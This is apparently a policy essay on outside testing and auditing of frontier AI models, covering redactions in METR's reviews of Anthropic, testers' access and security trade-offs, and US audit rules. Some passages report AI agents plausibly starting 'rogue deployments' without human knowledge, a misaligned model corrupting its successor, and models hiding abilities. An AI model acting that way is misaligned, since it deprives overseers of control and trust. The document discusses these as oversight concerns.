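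The choice of models to test also affects what the public learns. METR's catalogue of evaluations has 15 entries. Twelve are partnerships, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models, and the other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but the catalogue has no evaluation devoted to one of their models. The public therefore knows most about the companies that cooperate, and a company can avoid this kind of scrutiny before a launch by not inviting testers.

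Published criticism shows that developers' control over what testers publish isn't complete. In its May 2026 review of one part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It criticised the size and wording of Anthropic's staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

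METR's Frontier Risk Report also contains a finding that is unflattering to the four companies that took part. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make those deployments hard to stop.

This evidence shows that developers let some unfavourable findings through, but it can't show how much they stopped, because readers never see a blocked report. For example, companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report project silently before approving the use of any non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

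Some of the bias may come from testers. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the project and which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but METR had more reason to cut those that would offend a company than those that would please one. A ban on vetoes wouldn't remove that reason while the tester still needed the company's permission for the next test.

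Money adds to the pressure on testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. METR accepts no pay for this work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. Under either rule, a company could still choose not to invite a harsh critic back.

### Telling readers what is missing

One remedy is to mark each redaction where it occurs and let an outsider who has read the full text judge it. Anthropic tried this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which it published with an internal review and a review by METR. It asked METR to assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

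METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions small and reasonable. Most concerned how Anthropic trained its models and how the models differed from each other. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised two redacted points that were important to METR's assessment. This worked well, but it was a fairly easy case because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

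Readers also benefit from seeing what a review changed. METR reported that an earlier draft of its assessment contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final one had 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. For two later Anthropic reports, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, first for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and then in the May review. Publishing both reviews lets the public see the mistakes a critic found, even if the developer has since corrected them.

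A developer can leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that it had no specific redactions to assess, although Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A disclosure rule should therefore cover any important evidence that readers can't see, whether the developer blacked it out or only summarised it.

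Before METR published its November 2026 report on Anthropic, the company removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, according to a German translation of its statement on the redactions in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

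Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but because they support the same cuts, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have published the details if only its profits had been at stake.

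The redactions covered an important part of the argument. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It is also unclear whether the report shows that Anthropic tolerates bad news. Rapid progress worries people who want AI development to slow down, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

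Disclosing a redaction prevents readers from thinking they have seen everything, but it doesn't let them check the hidden evidence. A second organisation could check it by reading the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publishing whether it agreed. The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose that organisation. Each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but for a finding as important as METR's, that risk seems acceptable.

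A public register could reveal tests that never produce a report. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start, partly so that others can notice when results go unpublished. Developers and testers could register each test with a third party, which would keep the entry sealed until the model's release. Readers would then know that a tester had examined the model and published nothing, though not why. Some companies might refuse to take part if they could no longer leave silently, an option METR offered them as part of maintaining its relationships with them. A register would therefore work better as a legal requirement than as a condition each tester had to negotiate.

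## How should security be weighed against depth of access?

Strict security terms make a leak less likely, but they can stop a tester from finding a danger before release. Most people in this debate want testers to have some access but not full access. They disagree about how large each risk is, and about whether the developer or the tester should have to justify a particular kind of access.

### The case for restriction

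The argument for restricting access is that frontier models (the most advanced ones) are valuable and dangerous, every added tester gives attackers another way in, and some losses are irreversible. On this view, developers should give testers as little access as they can. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this position when it recommends sharing only the minimum information necessary. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has kept the right to withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks or to protect its intellectual property.

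Developers describe their own models as valuable and dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. If a model might be able to shut down a hospital's network, the developer has more reason to guard it, but the public also has more reason to want someone to test it.

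Every tester adds some risk. The security executive David Lindner relied on this point when he discussed the thousands of people who probably had access to Mythos Preview, but his estimate also suggests that a few evaluators add little. If 3,000 people can already use a model, a team of six makes that group 0.2% larger. The team may add more than 0.2% to the risk, since evaluators often get a version with fewer safeguards and may work on computers the developer doesn't control. But the developer can reduce that risk without turning evaluators away, by changing what they receive and where they work.

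The leaks at Meta and Mistral were irreversible because neither company could recall its weights, but most deep tests don't require the weights to leave the developer's servers. Releasing a dangerous model can also do irreversible harm, because withdrawing the model later doesn't undo an attack it helped someone carry out.

The conclusion depends on what "as little as they can" means. In computer security, "least privilege" means giving people only the access their task requires. Hurel and colleagues list it among their principles, alongside proportionality. If the task is to find out what a determined attacker could get a model to do, the least access sufficient for it may include fine-tuning. A developer that decides how little access to give before looking for a test that fits is applying the principle in the wrong order.

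### The case for depth

The opposing argument is that shallow tests miss dangers, that a missed danger reaches every user, and that controls can make deep access safe enough, so access should grow with the risk. Participants in a May 2026 meeting similarly thought, according to RUSI, that API testing was no longer adequate for the most advanced models and that access should deepen in proportion to the test's goals and risks. METR would ideally give outside researchers access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code.

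Che and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are good evidence that shallow tests miss dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests can also come too late, since testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Testers also need to be able to interpret what they see, and in the AuditBench experiment one tool that altered a model's activations made the investigating agent less successful. The premise that deeper access reveals dangers shallow tests miss is therefore well supported for fine-tuning but less so for access to internals.

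Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems affect users and others outside the company, who have little ability to scrutinise them. If testers miss a danger, a developer that keeps the weights can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release. This helps only if the developer notices the problem, and Irregular's faulty test environments went unnoticed for months. Considering only released models is also too narrow, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while in internal use at the company.

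Hurel and colleagues listed their controls to make deeper testing possible. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people paid to break into a company's systems). The comparison is limited because a stolen model keeps working, whereas last year's accounts soon lose much of their value to a thief. Controls at outside partners also failed several times in 2026. Without a count of leaks and near misses, nobody can show that a given set of controls is safe enough.

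A rule that access should grow with risk would give outsiders the deepest access to the models that would do the most damage if they leaked. Developers can reduce the risk of a leak by deepening access without adding testers. For example, they could let one well-protected team fine-tune a very dangerous model and let ten groups prompt a less capable one.

### Two weeks of fine-tuning

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with strong hacking ability, while keeping the weights private and blocking dangerous requests. An evaluation organisation asks for two weeks to fine-tune the model on solved hacking exercises, to see how much more a determined attacker could get from it. Charnock and colleagues pair this kind of access with at least 20 business days, so two weeks would allow only a few experiments.

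The developer could refuse and allow only prompting, run the fine-tuning on its own servers, or send the organisation a copy of the weights.

| | Refuse, but allow prompting | Host the fine-tuning | Hand over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test could find | Weak safeguards and abilities the model shows when asked | Also abilities that training has suppressed | Also problems that show only in the internals |
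| What could be lost | Transcripts and prompts that get past the safeguards | Also control of a more dangerous version while access lasts | The whole model |
| What the developer could undo | Close accounts and repair weaknesses | Also delete the altered copies | Nothing, once someone has made another copy |

With hosted fine-tuning, the organisation tests a separate, fine-tuned copy of the model through an API in a sealed cyber range, and the developer deletes the copy after two weeks. The developer still can't recall saved attack code, or undo an attack on a real company if the range turns out to be connected to the internet. The organisation takes a risk too, because the developer may be able to read its exercises.

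The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability the developer's own tests missed. If it does, testers would find it 40% of the time by prompting, 80% with hosted fine-tuning, and 85% with full access to the weights.

| Illustrative figures | Refuse | Host | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous ability exists and the test misses it | 6% | 2% | 1.5% |
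| Added chance of a security failure | 0% | 0.5%, misuse of an account | 1%, theft of the weights |

Hosting lowers the chance of missing the danger by four percentage points but adds a 0.5% chance that someone misuses an account. That is worthwhile unless the misuse would do more than eight times as much harm as the missed danger. Handing over the weights lowers the chance of a miss by only another half a percentage point and adds a 1% chance of theft. If misuse of an account is minor by comparison, a missed danger would have to be about twice as harmful as a theft to justify handing them over. That seems unlikely, because a thief would have the same abilities permanently, with no filters or logs.

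Hosting is harder to justify if the model is less likely to have a hidden ability. If the chance is 1% instead of 10%, hosting lowers the chance of a miss by only 0.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the missed danger would be at least 1.25 times as harmful as misuse of an account. Handing over the weights also becomes harder to justify, because the missed danger would have to be about 20 times as harmful as a theft.

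Refusing is also more reasonable if the developer offers a helpful-only version. That version would already attempt the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning would mainly show whether the model was hiding an ability or still had knowledge the developer had tried to remove. Without a helpful-only version, hosting looks like the best choice for a model this capable, provided both sides check that the cyber range is sealed before the two weeks begin.

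### Who should decide?

The developer knows most about its own security, but it has a reason to avoid a bad finding shortly before a launch. The evaluation organisation knows what its test requires, but it wouldn't suffer all the harm from a leak. The public could be harmed by a leak or by a problem that limited testing misses, and it usually has no say in the decision.

OpenAI decided how much access outside groups got in its embedded evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, Boise State Public Radio reports. She said talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.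 Both could be right, because OpenAI had a large say in which claims counted as key.

A better arrangement would divide the decision among the evaluation organisation, the developer and an independent body. The evaluation organisation would state the question it wants to answer and the access it needs. The developer could object on security grounds, but would have to propose another way to answer the same question. The developer would also keep the final say on whether the weights could leave its servers, since that couldn't be undone. The independent body would settle other disputes within a few days, and the developer would publish any refusal when it released the model.

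In the fine-tuning example, the developer would not have to give further reasons for declining to send the weights. If it also declined to host the test, it would have to explain why a helpful-only version would answer the question equally well. The arbiter would need technical staff who could judge that explanation, and no such arbiter exists yet.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI developers somewhat as accountants examine company finances. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction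 to AI.

Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence its conclusions deserve. These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe how much access a tester receives.

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them | Starting point for all frontier AI |
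| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible; pilots recommended |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots after AAL-3 |

Access would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. It could include a model's internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that the developer couldn't share directly.

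The AI summaries are the less convincing of these protections. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that their AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An auditor who couldn't see the original records would have trouble catching such errors.

To keep auditors reliable, the proposal would also have them disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Each audit would state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse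 if a change, such as a new version of the model, made those assumptions false.

The plan supports deeper access as risk grows, but it leaves the hardest security problem for later. Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. Until someone can, even a good audit will depend partly on the developer's honesty. The paper lists 48 contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, all of which could gain work from such a system, though it says contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

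### What American audit rules add

Some audit rules now exist or will soon take effect. None expressly gives an auditor the right to test a model.

| Rule | Key date | Access to records | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | No right created | No right created |
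| White House accord | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Left to each company | Left to each company |

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. An auditor might argue that "materials" includes the model when the only way to check a safeguard is to try it. But the audit concerns compliance with the Act, so a developer could reply that records are enough.

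NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. In the fine-tuning example, a developer would have to show that it had allowed outside fine-tuning tests only if it had promised them in its published safety framework. Otherwise, it could refuse the organisation and still pass this part of the audit. New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own law after months of negotiations.

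The Illinois law also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from both outsiders and staff, which gives the auditor a reason to examine the terms for testers. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the Act, so it doesn't trigger the public report that a developer must issue with a new model. A theft of weights must be reported only if it leads to injury, death or catastrophic harm, so Illinois might not learn of a leak through a tester.

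The public gets a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. It also reports that two federal legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, and that independent audits are also under consideration at the federal level.

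California's AB 1405 bars unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit" from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an organisation that only measured a model's hacking ability would probably not be covered. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reports.

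AB 1405 doesn't require a developer to show an auditor anything, but the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in access. This would make a refusal harder to hide from the company's board, though the law sends the report to the audited company, not the public. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. That helps anyone checking an audit later but conflicts with the usual security advice to destroy a developer's data after a test.

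*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord is voluntary. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The outsider would assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). An outsider might try to do this from records alone, or might attack the model to see whether the monitoring detects the attack.

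The accord leaves that choice to the companies. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the law firm Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules, but the accord doesn't answer her question.

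Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded evaluations to the accord, but they give quite different access. Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with METR except user data, legal information and details of model architecture, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*. OpenAI chose narrower projects, which thezvi thinks plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Sam Altman's separate promise of employee-like access.

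At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work before those standards exist. They could use that month to negotiate access to the models, because the accord won't give it to them.
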